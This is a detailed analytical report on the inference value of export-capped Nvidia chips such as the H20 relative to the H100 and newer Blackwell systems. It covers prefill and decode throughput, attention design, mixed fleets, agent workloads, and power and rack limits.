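DeepSeek has published throughput figures for its models on H800s, and Ant Group has published figures for DeepSeek's models on H20s. Both companies run prefill and decode on separate groups of servers, so each phase can be compared on its own. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a repost of DeepSeek's account, gives averages of 73,700 input tokens per second for prefill and 14,800 output tokens per second for decode over one day in February 2025.

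The repost attributes these speeds to each H800, which overstates the chip's speed eightfold. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* gives them per node, or server of eight chips. DeepSeek's other numbers confirm the per-node reading. DeepSeek processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens that day. At the stated speeds, that takes about 95 servers for prefill and 131 for decode, or 227 in total. DeepSeek reported using 226.75 on average.

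Zhang and colleagues measured 16,500 input tokens and 5,700 output tokens per second on servers with eight H20s. Neither figure is fairly comparable with DeepSeek's. Dividing them by DeepSeek's figures would give ratios of 0.22 for prefill and 0.39 for decode.

DeepSeek's input figure includes text that its servers had already processed for an earlier request and could load from disk. These cache hits made up 56.3% of the input. Excluding them, each H800 server processed about 32,200 tokens per second, which raises the H20's rate for prefill to 0.51.

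The output figures were measured at different speeds per user. Ant Group reached 5,700 tokens per second per server in its slowest tier of service, which allows up to 70 milliseconds per token. DeepSeek's users received a token every 45 to 50 milliseconds, or 20 to 22 per second. Ant Group's middle tier, which allows up to 50 milliseconds, is closer to DeepSeek's speed. In that tier, each H20 generated 675 tokens per second for 32 users, or about 21 per user. That is 5,400 per server, which lowers the rate for decode slightly, to 0.36.

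Ant Group's and DeepSeek's context lengths are already similar. Ant Group's test used inputs of 4,096 tokens and outputs of 1,536, so context averaged about 4,900 tokens during decode. DeepSeek's average was 4,989.

DeepSeek's daily averages come from real traffic, while Ant Group ran a controlled benchmark. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) is a closer match to Ant Group's benchmark because it tested uncapped H100s with SGLang, the open-source software Ant Group also used. DeepSeek has also published a benchmark, in which each H800 generated 2,324 tokens per second.

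| Phase | H20 server (tokens/s) | Compared with | That server (tokens/s) | H20's conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 16,500 | H800, DeepSeek's daily average without cache hits | 32,200 | 0.51 |
| Prefill | 16,500 | H100, LMSYS benchmark | 50,300 | 0.33 |
| Decode | 5,400 | H800, DeepSeek's daily average | 14,800 | 0.36 |
| Decode | 5,400 | H800, DeepSeek's benchmark | 18,600 | 0.29 |
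| Decode | 5,400 | H100, LMSYS benchmark | 17,400 | 0.31 |

The benchmark comparisons are the better guide, and in them the H20 performs at about 0.3 of an H100 in both prefill and decode. That is twice the ratio of the chips' peak arithmetic speeds in prefill, but only a quarter of the theoretical ratio in decode, where the H20 should have the advantage.

Utilisation explains the prefill result, as it did for training. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion weights per token, so processing one takes about 74 billion operations, excluding attention. By that count, Ant Group's H20s ran at about 52% of their 8-bit peak, and LMSYS's H100s at 24%. One reason is that Ant Group could keep each copy of the model on one server, while LMSYS spread it over four and had to send tokens across the network.

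In decode, the H20s were close to their arithmetic limit. When Ant Group raised the number of users per chip from 32 to 48, throughput rose by only 6%, from 675 to 714 tokens per second. Each H100 or H800 still had unused arithmetic capacity and could generate text for far more users at the same speed.

The decode rates are probably slightly too favourable to the H20. Ant Group calculated attention in 8-bit numbers, which raised throughput by up to 17%, while DeepSeek's service used 16-bit numbers for attention. LMSYS's decode figure is partly simulated, because the team imitated speculative decoding, a method that drafts several tokens at once, instead of running it.

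The H20's full-speed NVLink helped it in these tests. Ant Group ran decode on groups of 16 chips in two servers, so about half of the traffic between experts stayed on NVLink. With 32 chips, only about a quarter did, and throughput at 32 users per chip fell from 675 to 585 tokens per second. The larger group was slightly faster for small batches, because each chip held fewer experts and so read fewer weights.

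### How the model's attention changes the rate

DeepSeek's models are unusually poorly suited to the H20 because they use multi-head latent attention. As Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains, the chip stores a compressed version of each conversation's record, so it has less to read for each new token. But it also does much more arithmetic on each byte it reads. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* puts the attention in DeepSeek-V3 at 512 operations per byte, below the H800's changeover point of 591 but far above the H20's 74.

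Qwen3 models use grouped-query attention, in which several parts of the attention calculation share one section of the record. The larger Qwen3 model, with 235 billion weights, reads 2.7 times as much data as DeepSeek-V3 per output token but does only 32 operations per byte. StepFun designed its Step-3 model to fall between the two, at 128 operations per byte. Step-3's attention reads about a tenth less data than DeepSeek-V3's and does less than a quarter of the arithmetic.

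The table shows what these differences mean for the H20, with all rates relative to an H800. The calculated rates come from applying the roofline formula to StepFun's operation and byte counts for the whole model, assuming batches large enough that reading the weights takes a negligible share of the time. The measured rates come from StepFun's tests of the attention layers alone, on four chips with 256 conversations.

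| Model | Attention operations per byte | Whole model, calculated, 8,000 tokens | Whole model, calculated, 32,000 tokens | Attention only, measured, 8,000 tokens | Attention only, measured, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Step-3 | 128 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 512 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

On paper, then, the same H20 is worth six times as much for a long conversation with Qwen3 as for one with DeepSeek-V3. A Chinese company that has mostly H20s can get more out of them by choosing or designing a suitable model, so the conversion rate depends partly on a decision it makes after buying the chips.

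The measurements support this for DeepSeek-V3 and Step-3 but not for Qwen3, where the H20 should have been faster than the H800 but took about twice as long. A likely cause is that Hopper chips process rows in blocks of 64. In Qwen3, only 16 rows share each section of the record, so they fill a quarter of a block and the rest of the arithmetic is wasted, whereas Step-3 has 64 rows per section and fills the block. If that is the cause, better software could raise the H20's rate for Qwen3 considerably.

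Somala argues that latent attention widens the gap between leading and weaker chips for short and medium conversations, but that memory still limits very long ones, which would help weaker chips catch up. StepFun's results suggest the opposite for the H20. Arithmetic and memory reads grow together as a conversation gets longer, so the number of operations per byte stays the same, and the H20's measured rate for DeepSeek-V3 fell from 0.30 to 0.23. Somala is right that latent attention helps both kinds of chip in absolute terms, since smaller records leave room for more users.

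### Mixture-of-experts models and speculative decoding

Mixture-of-experts models suit the H20 because each expert works on only a few of the tokens in a batch. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 3.5% of its experts for each token, so a chip needs a batch about 28 times as large to do the same arithmetic per byte of weights. For the expert layers, the changeover point rises from 37 tokens to about 1,050 on H20s and from 295 to about 8,400 on H800s.

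Operators can collect such large batches through expert parallelism, but the network limits how many tokens reach the experts in time. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* calculates the smallest share of experts that a model can use per token without the network becoming the bottleneck. At 50 milliseconds per token, that share is 5.8% for H800s and 0.7% for H20s.

DeepSeek-V3's 3.5% is too small a share for the H800 to reach its full arithmetic speed without workarounds, such as spreading the experts over more than ten servers. The H20 doesn't need these workarounds. Its minimum rises to only 1.4% with the four network cards per server that Ant Group had, instead of the eight that StepFun assumed. This is probably one reason the H20 did better in the DeepSeek-R1 tests than the calculated rate of 0.17.

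StepFun gave Step-3 a larger share, about 8%, so that it would run well on H800s. StepFun also runs the model's attention and expert layers on separate groups of chips, which can be of different types. A company could use H20s for attention, where their bandwidth helps most, and H800s for the experts. In StepFun's own test, which used only one type of Hopper chip, Step-3 generated 4,039 tokens per second per chip, compared with 2,324 in DeepSeek's benchmark of DeepSeek-V3 at the same speed per user.

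Speculative decoding tends to lower the H20's rate in large batches. A small, fast component drafts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one step. If the drafts are good, the chip produces several tokens each time it reads the weights. But checking takes extra arithmetic, some of which is wasted when the model rejects a draft.

Zhang and colleagues measured how longer drafts affect throughput on H20s. With one user per chip, checking four tokens per step instead of two raised throughput from 43 to 52 tokens per second. With 32 users, it lowered throughput from 675 to 554 because the chips had no spare computing capacity. An H100 reaches its computing limit at a much larger batch size, so longer drafts can still help it with more users.

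Speculative decoding with better drafts can still speed up an H20 at moderate batch sizes. In tests by LMSYS with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and inputs of 8,000 tokens, speculative decoding reduced the time per token from 26 to 6 milliseconds for one conversation (about 4.5-fold) and from 32 to 15 milliseconds for 16 conversations at once (about 2.1-fold).

### The H800 and A800

The H800's slower NVLink seems to matter little for large-scale inference. In the LMSYS benchmark, H100s generated 6.6% less text than DeepSeek's H800s, despite having more than twice the NVLink bandwidth. DeepSeek's software was probably better, which could hide a small loss from the slower links. But both systems spread the model over at least nine servers, so much of the traffic used the network between servers, which the export rules had not limited. A conversion rate of about 1.0 is reasonable for services like these.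 It could be lower for a model that runs on a single server and depends on NVLink for every layer.

An A800 is worth more for decode than its peak arithmetic alone would indicate, because it has 60% of an H100's memory bandwidth. In StepFun's attention tests, A800s ran at 0.53 times the speed of H800s for Step-3 and 0.46 to 0.48 times for Qwen3. If A800s are also half as fast on the rest of the model, the 121,000 in the reference fleet would count as about 60,000 H100s for decode, compared with 38,000 by peak arithmetic.

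## Combining workloads in one conversion rate

Most fleets do several kinds of work, so an H20 that counts as 0.15 of an H100 in prefill and 1.2 in decode needs one rate for the mix. Suppose an H100 spends a share *w* of its time on each phase, and the capped chip's conversion rate for that phase is *r*. Then:

combined rate = 1 ÷ (*w*₁/*r*₁ + *w*₂/*r*₂ + …)

The formula adds up the hours a chip needs for each part of the work. If an H100 spends half an hour on prefill and half an hour on decode, an H20 needs 0.5 ÷ 0.15, or 3.33 hours, for the same prefill and 0.5 ÷ 1.2, or 0.42 hours, for the same decode. The total is 3.75 hours, so the H20 counts as 1 ÷ 3.75, or 0.27, of an H100. If decode takes up 90% of the H100's hour, the H20 needs 1.42 hours and counts as 0.71 of an H100.

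| Decode's share of H100 time | H20's combined rate | Simple average of the two rates | Share of its own time the H20 spends on prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.41 | 96% |
| 50% | 0.27 | 0.68 | 89% |
| 75% | 0.44 | 0.94 | 73% |
| 90% | 0.71 | 1.10 | 47% |
| 95% | 0.89 | 1.15 | 30% |

A simple average is much too high because it ignores how long the H20 spends on prefill, its weak phase. An operator who relied on the average to replace 1,000 H100s that split their time evenly between prefill and decode would buy about 1,500 H20s, but the job needs 3,750. Even an H20 that could decode instantly would be worth only 0.30 of an H100 on that mix. The real H20 matches an H100 only when prefill takes up less than 3% of the H100's time.

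The simple average is correct if the shares describe how the H20 divides its own time. An H20 that spends half its time on prefill and half on decode does 0.675 of an H100's work. But eight-ninths of that work is decode, so the mix differs from the one the H100 was handling.

### Finding the shares

Each workload's share must be measured in chip time, which can differ a lot from its share of tokens. DeepSeek published figures for one day in February 2025, when input made up 78% of the tokens its service handled but prefill used only 42% of its H800 servers, partly because the servers loaded more than half of the input from disk.

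With that split, the paper rates of 0.15 for prefill and 1.2 for decode give the H20 a combined rate of 0.30. The benchmark rates for DeepSeek-R1, about 0.33 for prefill and 0.31 for decode, give 0.32. The results agree by chance, because the paper rates are too low for prefill and too high for decode, and these errors cancel at this split. With 90% decode, the paper rates would give 0.71 and the benchmark rates 0.31.

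The same formula can include training. If a company's H100s spend half their time on training, 20% on prefill and 30% on decode, and an H20 is worth 0.2 of an H100 for training, the combined rate is about 0.245 with either set of inference rates. Training dominates the result because it is slow on H20s and takes up half of the H100s' time. One million H20s would then do the work of about 245,000 H100s, compared with 150,000 if converted by peak arithmetic performance.

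The same correction applies to published counts. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the 139,117 H20s sold in early 2024 count as 20,807 H100e. They would count as about 37,000 at a combined rate of 0.27, and about 98,000 at 0.71.

### Giving each chip the work that suits it

The calculations so far assume that every chip does the same mix of prefill, decode and training. DeepSeek and Ant Group already run prefill and decode on separate servers, and a company with several kinds of chip could assign them to different phases, using H20s for decode and stronger chips for prefill and training.

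Two hypothetical fleets each have 500 H20s, but only one also has 600 H100s. Both run work that an H100 would split evenly between the phases. The rates are again 0.15 and 1.2.

| Fleet | Every chip does both phases | Best assignment of phases | H20s' contribution per chip, best assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 H20s | 133 H100s | 133 H100s | 0.27 |
| 500 H20s and 600 H100s | 733 H100s | 1,200 H100s | 1.20 |

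A fleet of 500 H20s does the work of 133 H100s. Assigning each chip to either prefill or decode doesn't increase that, because 444 of the chips would have to do prefill. In the mixed fleet, 600 H100s handle all the prefill and the 500 H20s handle all the decode, which they do as fast as 600 H100s would. Together they do work that would normally take 1,200 H100s, so the H20s add the equivalent of 600 H100s to this fleet.

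An additional H20 adds 1.2 H100-equivalents only while it can take over decode from an H100. In the mixed fleet, the first 500 H20s do all of the decode. Beyond that, some H20s have to do prefill, and each additional one adds only 0.27. In a fleet with more H20s than its decode work needs, an extra H100 adds about 1.8 H100-equivalents, because it frees several H20s from prefill. A small shipment of uncapped chips could therefore help a company that has mostly H20s more than one would expect from the number of chips.

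The reference fleet of January 2025 has far too many H20s for all of them to benefit from running prefill and decode on different chips. Its H800s and A800s have about 154,000 H100e of arithmetic. If the work is split evenly between the two phases, they can do enough prefill to keep about 128,000 H20s busy with decode. The other 870,000 or so H20s would add 0.27 H100e each. Assigning prefill to the H800s and A800s and decode to the H20s in this way would raise the fleet's total from about 420,000 to 540,000 H100e.

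The balance looks better across all the chips in China. ChinaTalk estimates that the country's chips other than H20s, including Huawei's and smuggled ones, total about 1.6 million H100e. China's 1.5 million H20s could in theory decode as fast as 1.8 million H100s. All the H20s could therefore specialise in decode if it made up more than about 53% of the country's AI work, including training. In practice, the chips are split among many companies, and a company with surplus H20s can't easily use another's H100s for prefill.

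These gains also depend on the H20 being much better at one phase than the other. In the DeepSeek-R1 benchmarks, it was worth about 0.3 of an H100 in both phases, so assigning the phases to different chips would gain almost nothing. The gains should be largest for models with grouped-query attention and long conversations, which suit the H20's memory, if the software can use that memory well.

Splitting the phases also requires sending each conversation's KV cache from the prefill chip to the decode chip. For Qwen3 32B, the cache for an 8,000-token conversation is about 1.07 gigabytes, which takes 21 milliseconds to send at 50 gigabytes per second. An H100 needs at least 250 milliseconds to process the 8,000 tokens, so the transfer adds relatively little time if the chips share a fast network.

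Response-time targets can matter more. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes tests of a serving system called TaiChi. In those tests, separate chips for the two phases worked better when users needed fast output after the first token, while using the same chips for both worked better when the first token had to arrive quickly and later ones could be slower. TaiChi combined the two approaches and completed up to 40% more requests within both time limits than the best system that used only one.

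Companies are already building such mixed systems. An article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026) describes one from Intel and SambaNova in which GPUs handle prefill, SambaNova's chips handle decode, and CPUs run the tools. ByteDance has also studied serving models on a mix of chips.

### How agents change the shares

An AI agent works through a task in many steps. At each step it sends the model the session's history, receives an instruction such as a command to run, and adds the result to the history. The input therefore grows throughout the session while each output stays short.

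*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a benchmark that SemiAnalysis built from 393 of its own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*, the session recordings omit the prompts and code but keep the length and timing of each request and the extra agents that a session starts for subtasks. In tests with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and the median output was 413 tokens. One request in ten had more than 272,000 input tokens. SemiAnalysis' older benchmark used fixed requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

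The medians imply over 200 input tokens for each output token, compared with 3.6 in DeepSeek's service in February 2025. However, most of the input is history, which a server doesn't need to process again if it has kept its KV cache. As a session gets longer, the share of input from the cache approaches 100%.

The next table shows how much this matters for a request with 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. It uses the speeds LMSYS reached on a server with eight H100s, which were 50,300 input tokens per second for new text and 17,400 output tokens per second. The calculation assumes that loading from the cache takes no time.

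| Input loaded from cache | Input tokens still to process | Prefill's share of H100 time | H20's combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88,000 | 99% | 0.15 |
| 90% | 8,800 | 88% | 0.17 |
| 95% | 4,400 | 79% | 0.18 |
| 99% | 880 | 42% | 0.30 |

Agent work therefore remains mostly prefill until nearly all input is cached. With 95% cached, the server still processes about 11 new input tokens for each output token, whereas DeepSeek's servers processed 1.6. An H20 would gain little from its fast memory, and at the benchmark rates for DeepSeek-R1 it would stay near 0.3 H100-equivalents in every row.

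LMSYS measured those speeds with much shorter conversations, so the table probably overstates prefill's share. Long records slow both phases, but probably slow decode more, because fewer conversations fit in memory at once. If decode slowed five times as much as prefill, the figures for 95% would be the same as those now shown for 99%.

The formula also assumes that both chips process the same tokens, which may not be true when their memory capacities differ. Suppose an H20's larger memory lets it load 95% of the input from its cache, while an H100 loads only 90%. The H100 then has twice as much prefill to do, and the H20's rate rises from 0.18 to 0.33.

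A server can avoid much of that extra work by keeping older records in its ordinary memory. Quilici and colleagues tested this on Nvidia's B300 and on the B200, which has less memory. With 384 agents at once, the B300s' own memory already held 91% of the input, and the server's held about 1%. With 196 agents, the B200s' own memory held only 73%, but the server's held nearly 20%, so the combined shares were similar.

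Ordinary server memory is slower, though. The H200 did well with few agents, but with many it ran short of high-bandwidth memory, and fetching records from the server's memory made responses too slow. SemiAnalysis doesn't list the H20 among the chips it tested, but the standard version has 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory against the H200's 141, so it would probably run short with fewer agents.

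Storage can matter even more than the choice of chip. Nexithon Technologies reports a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran 512 simultaneous coding sessions on eight B300s. When the chips could keep records only in their own memory, 60% of the prefill repeated earlier work. Adding shared flash storage raised output 3.7-fold. WEKA has a commercial interest in this result, but the test shows how the same eight chips can have very different values with the same H100e count.

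### Epoch's Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI's index, published on November 9, 2026, is an attempt to combine these effects into one number. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026) accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as peak arithmetic. Epoch built the index because, as Stewart explains, inference performance can improve much more from one chip to the next than operations per second do.

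The index models how much agent work each chip can do and expresses the result in GB300-equivalents, so one GB300 scores 1. The GB300 is a Blackwell chip that Nvidia connects in groups of 72. The workload is the same for every chip, so differences in score come from the hardware rather than from the requests each chip receives.

Epoch estimates that a GB300 can do about 25 times as much agent work as an H100, although its 8-bit peak is 2.5 times as high, according to Nexithon Technologies. If the GB300 is set to 1, an H100 therefore scores about 0.04. The GB300 scores about 1.9 times as high as the B300, which has the same silicon but comes in groups of eight.

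The factor of 25 is roughly the product of 1.9 from larger groups and 13 from the difference between a B300 and an H100, both in groups of eight. A B300 has about 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit arithmetic, 2.4 times its memory bandwidth and 3.6 times its memory. None of these alone is close to 13, but memory can matter more than its ratio suggests. If a model's weights take up 60 gigabytes on each chip, an H100 has 20 gigabytes left for conversations and a B300 has 228, or 11 times as much.

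Nvidia's results from AgentX suggest that 25 is plausible. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the GB300 achieved up to 15 times the H200's throughput per megawatt. Its advantage per chip is larger, because a GB300 draws more power than an H200. The advantage over an H100 should be larger still, since the H100 is weaker than the H200, but these results are the manufacturer's best cases.

Nexithon Technologies' account gives no score for the H20, but the earlier rates allow a rough estimate. If an H20 is worth between 0.15 and 1.2 H100s on agent work, it would score between 0.006 and 0.048. One million H20s would then equal 6,000 to 48,000 GB300s, compared with about 60,000 by 8-bit arithmetic. So an H20 can compare well with an H100 and still be further behind the newest American chips than its arithmetic suggests.

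The index could also give different scores to the H100, H800 and H200, which Epoch's usual count treats as equal.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that Epoch combined the index with chip sales data and found that the world's capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. The average unit of 8-bit capacity therefore became about 1.8 times as useful for agent work, as expected when newer chips make up more of the total.

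A fleet of H20s gets none of that improvement from new hardware. Suppose a country has 10% of the world's capacity on both measures, and its arithmetic capacity grows as fast as the world's, but it buys only the same types of chip as before. Its share of arithmetic would stay at 10%, but its share of agent capacity would fall to 5.7% within a year, a decline that H100e totals would not show.

### What a single index has to assume

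The choice of model can change the conversion rate several-fold. Nvidia reports an advantage for the GB300 over the H200 of up to 15 times on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, and up to 80 times on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. Part of the difference may come from software, since nobody had yet focused on optimising Kimi K3 for Hopper chips, according to Quilici and colleagues. A fleet of H20s, H800s and H200s would look much weaker against Blackwell chips in an index based on Kimi K3 than in one based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

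An index must also specify how fast each user receives tokens. Nexithon Technologies cites tests of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, which produced 48,900 tokens per second when it served 1,536 requests at once. Each user received only 32 tokens per second, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five requests, each user received 161 tokens per second, but the total fell to 804. Serving many users slowly favours chips with high arithmetic throughput, so the H20 comes closer to the H100 when serving a few users quickly.

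The right assumption depends partly on demand. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. If so, operators have good reason to fill their batches as far as memory and response times allow, which tends to lower the H20's conversion rate.

Some benchmarks report results for a specified service instead of a general score. Artificial Analysis, for example, counts how many agents a system can support per megawatt at set response speeds. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) maps cost, speed and accuracy for different workloads instead of producing a single ranking. It also measures the time an agent spends waiting for tools, which a faster accelerator doesn't shorten.

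A map suits a buyer who knows what the chips will do, but an analyst comparing countries still needs totals. Separate totals for training, prefill and decode would be a workable compromise. The reference fleet's million H20s, for instance, would count as 150,000 to 260,000 H100s for training, 150,000 to 330,000 for prefill, and 300,000 to 1.2 million for decode. A reader could then combine the rates for any mix of work, or see how much the fleet would gain from using its H20s only for decode.

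## Performance per watt and per rack

The conversion rates so far compare one chip with another, which suits a buyer who can get only so many chips. A data-centre operator may run out of power or rack space first. The useful measure is work done per watt if the site has a fixed power supply, or work done per rack if a hall has a fixed number of racks, each with limited power and cooling.

In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that Chinese companies had to keep most of their licensed H200s in Hong Kong, which couldn't power them. James gives 100,000 chips as one company's maximum. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would need 70 megawatts.

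China as a whole seems to be limited more by chips than by power. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) describes the country's power as abundant. Rates per chip are therefore usually better for national totals, though rates per watt or per rack are usually better for particular sites.

### Arithmetic and bandwidth per watt

The simplest calculation divides each chip's peak by its thermal design power (TDP). For 8-bit arithmetic, that gives:

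H100: 1,979 trillion ÷ 700 watts = 2.83 trillion operations per second per watt

H20: 296 trillion ÷ 400 watts = 0.74 trillion operations per second per watt

The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic throughput per chip, but 26% per watt because it draws less power. Nvidia cut its throughput much more than its power, since the full-size die, memory and links still use electricity.

The result is reversed for memory bandwidth. The H20 reads 10 gigabytes per second per watt and the H100 reads 4.8, so the H20 counts as 2.1 H100s. The H20's rate again differs eightfold between the two measures, because dividing by power changes both rates in the same proportion.

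The A800 has the same TDP as the H20. Per watt, the A800 has 55% of the H100's arithmetic throughput and about the same memory bandwidth. The H800 matches the H100 on both measures.

Golden, Wu and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for other accelerators in *The xPU-athalon* (2026). To match one H100's peak arithmetic throughput, AMD's MI300X needs 0.81 times the H100's power, and the Cerebras CS-3, a processor made from a whole silicon wafer, needs 0.54 times. An H20 fleet needs 3.8 times the H100's power.

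### What TDP leaves out

A data centre also powers the servers' main processors, network cards and fans, the switches between servers, and the cooling, and it loses some energy in power conversion. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre typically draws about twice the total TDP of its chips, or 1,400 watts for each H100.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures the part of this overhead that lies outside the IT equipment. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* defines it as the total energy used divided by the energy that the IT equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.25, cooling and power conversion add a quarter to the IT equipment's consumption.

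That is the limit China set for new large data centres by the end of 2025. Older sites often exceed it. In an Uptime Institute survey (2025), 84% of Chinese facilities had a PUE below 1.5, though few Chinese operators responded.

With a PUE of 1.25, an H100's 1,400 watts break down into 700 for the chip, 420 for the other computing equipment and 280 for cooling and power conversion. An H20 server needs much the same processors and network cards as an H100 server. If the other equipment also takes 420 watts per H20, the total is:

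(400 + 420) × 1.25 = 1,025 watts per H20

An H20 then draws 73% as much power as an H100, compared with 57% by TDP alone, so its rates per watt fall. The true figure is probably between the two, because fans and power supplies use less energy in a server with cooler chips. The table shows the H20's rates under both assumptions. The last two rows are based on the earlier estimates for real work.

| Measure | H100s per H20 | Per watt, overhead proportional to TDP | Per watt, same overhead per chip in the server |
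|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.19 | 2.09 | 1.63 |
| Memory capacity | 1.20 | 2.10 | 1.64 |
| Training, middle estimate | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Serving DeepSeek-R1 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

A 100-megawatt site could run about 71,000 H100s or, with the same overhead per chip, 98,000 H20s. The H20s would have as much arithmetic throughput as 14,600 H100s and as much memory bandwidth as 116,000. If the site held H20s, an analyst who knew only its power supply and assumed it held H100s would overestimate its arithmetic throughput almost fivefold.

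On these assumptions, the January 2025 reference fleet would need about 1.3 gigawatts. It counts as 304,000 H100e by peak arithmetic performance, but that many real H100s would need only about 430 megawatts.

### Power draw in use

Chips often draw less than their TDP. Golden and colleagues measured Nvidia's A100 and H100 drawing about 45% to 60% of TDP during decode, when the arithmetic units are often idle, waiting for data from memory. For an H100, that is 315 to 420 watts, close to the H20's full TDP of 400 watts.

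The measurements didn't include the H20, so its power draw in decode is uncertain. If it drew the same share of its TDP as the H100, 45% to 60%, it would still deliver 2.1 times as much bandwidth per watt. But the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit with a few dozen users, when an H100 still has ample capacity to spare. The H20's arithmetic units would therefore be busier, and it would probably run closer to its TDP. At the full 400 watts, it would deliver only 0.94 to 1.25 times as much bandwidth per watt as the H100.

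The H20's apparent twofold advantage could therefore largely disappear in use. TDP is still the safer figure for deciding how many chips a site can support, since the same chips may have to run prefill or training at much higher power. Measured power draw is better for estimating how much electricity they will use.

### One 20-kilowatt rack

A rack's power budget covers only the equipment inside it, not the building's cooling or power conversion. On the assumptions above, an eight-chip H100 server draws 8 × 1,120 watts, or about 9.0 kilowatts, and an eight-chip H20 server draws 8 × 820 watts, or about 6.6 kilowatts. A 20-kilowatt rack can power two H100 servers or three H20 servers.

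| | Two H100 servers | Three H20 servers | H20 rack relative to H100 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 16 | 24 | 1.5 |
| Power (kW) | 17.9 | 19.7 | 1.10 |
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | 31,700 | 7,100 | 0.22 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 53.6 | 96 | 1.79 |
| Memory (GB) | 1,280 | 2,304 | 1.80 |

With the extra memory, each H20 server can hold a full copy of DeepSeek-R1 at 8 bits, so the rack can run three copies. The H100 rack has room for only one, spread over both servers. But if each H20 does 0.3 of an H100's work when serving this model, the H20 rack still produces less than half the H100 rack's output.

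The server figures are estimates, but the result doesn't depend much on how the power used by equipment other than the chips scales. If that power fell in proportion to the chips' power, an H20 server would use 5.1 kilowatts, and a fourth server would still not quite fit.

The size of the power budget matters more, because operators install whole servers. With 18 kilowatts, a rack can power two servers of either kind, so an H20 rack has 0.15 times the arithmetic throughput of an H100 rack and 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. With 14 kilowatts, a rack can power one H100 server or two H20 servers, so the ratios double to 0.30 and 2.4. The 18-kilowatt ratios also apply to a hall with plenty of power but little space, because each server position holds eight chips of either kind.

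### Racks with 72 linked chips

These comparisons treat a rack as a collection of separate servers. That is accurate for H100s and H20s, because NVLink connects only the eight chips inside each server and the network between servers is much slower.

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72 systems connect 72 chips by NVLink in one rack, so a large mixture-of-experts model can spread its experts over all of them without using the slower network. Each chip then stores fewer weights, which leaves more memory for conversations. Each expert also receives tokens from many more users at once, so the chips can do more work for every byte of weights they read.

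Tests by Patel and colleagues in February 2026 separate the effect of the links between chips from that of the chip itself. They compared the GB200 in its 72-chip rack with the B200, a similar Blackwell chip in an eight-chip server. When each user received 60 tokens per second, a GB200 produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200. At 130 tokens per second per user, the GB200 had almost no advantage, because batches have to be small at that speed and the work then fits within eight linked chips.

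The H100 was much further behind the GB300 system, which achieved up to 65 times its performance on DeepSeek's model with both in 8-bit, and up to 100 times with the GB300 in 4-bit. Patel and colleagues gave the H100s a strong setup, with separate prefill and decode, experts spread over several servers, and speculative decoding. But these gaps are the largest found at any speed, so they don't apply to inference in general.

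Counting chips by peak arithmetic performance leaves out the benefit of linking them together. By that measure, 72 GB300s equal about 180 H100s or 1,200 H20s, regardless of how the chips are connected. The 1,200 H20s would fill 50 of the 20-kilowatt racks and form 150 separate groups of eight linked chips.

But an operator can't simply replace one of those racks with a GB300 system. Each GB300 draws more than an H200's 700 watts, so the chips alone need over 50 kilowatts. A hall with plenty of electricity but old racks may be unable to supply or cool a system that would do far more work for the same total power.

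Huawei has also built a large linked system, the CloudMatrix 384, from its Ascend 910C chips. According to Patel, Nishball and Xie, it competes directly with the GB200 NVL72, but the GB200 NVL72 performs 2.6 times as many operations per watt. Accepting that lower efficiency is reasonable for a country that has spare electricity but is short of advanced chips.

### AgentPerf's test of agents per megawatt

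Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) measures how many AI agents a system can run at once per megawatt. The benchmark replays recorded sessions in which coding agents fixed issues in public software projects. A session can last up to 200 turns, and requests range from about 5,000 to 131,000 input tokens, with a mean of about 27,000. The first results, published in June 2026, are for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

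A system must meet fixed service targets. In the slowest tier, at least three-quarters of requests must receive 20 or more output tokens per second, and 95% must receive their first token within 10 seconds. The next tier requires 60 tokens per second and a first token within 5 seconds, and the fastest requires 180 tokens per second and a first token within 3 seconds. The test doubles the number of agents until the system misses a target, then narrows the range to find the largest number the system can sustain.

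Operators may use the methods they would use in a real service, such as reusing the cache, drafting several tokens at once, and separating prefill from decode. Artificial Analysis checks accuracy so that a system can't gain speed by giving worse answers.

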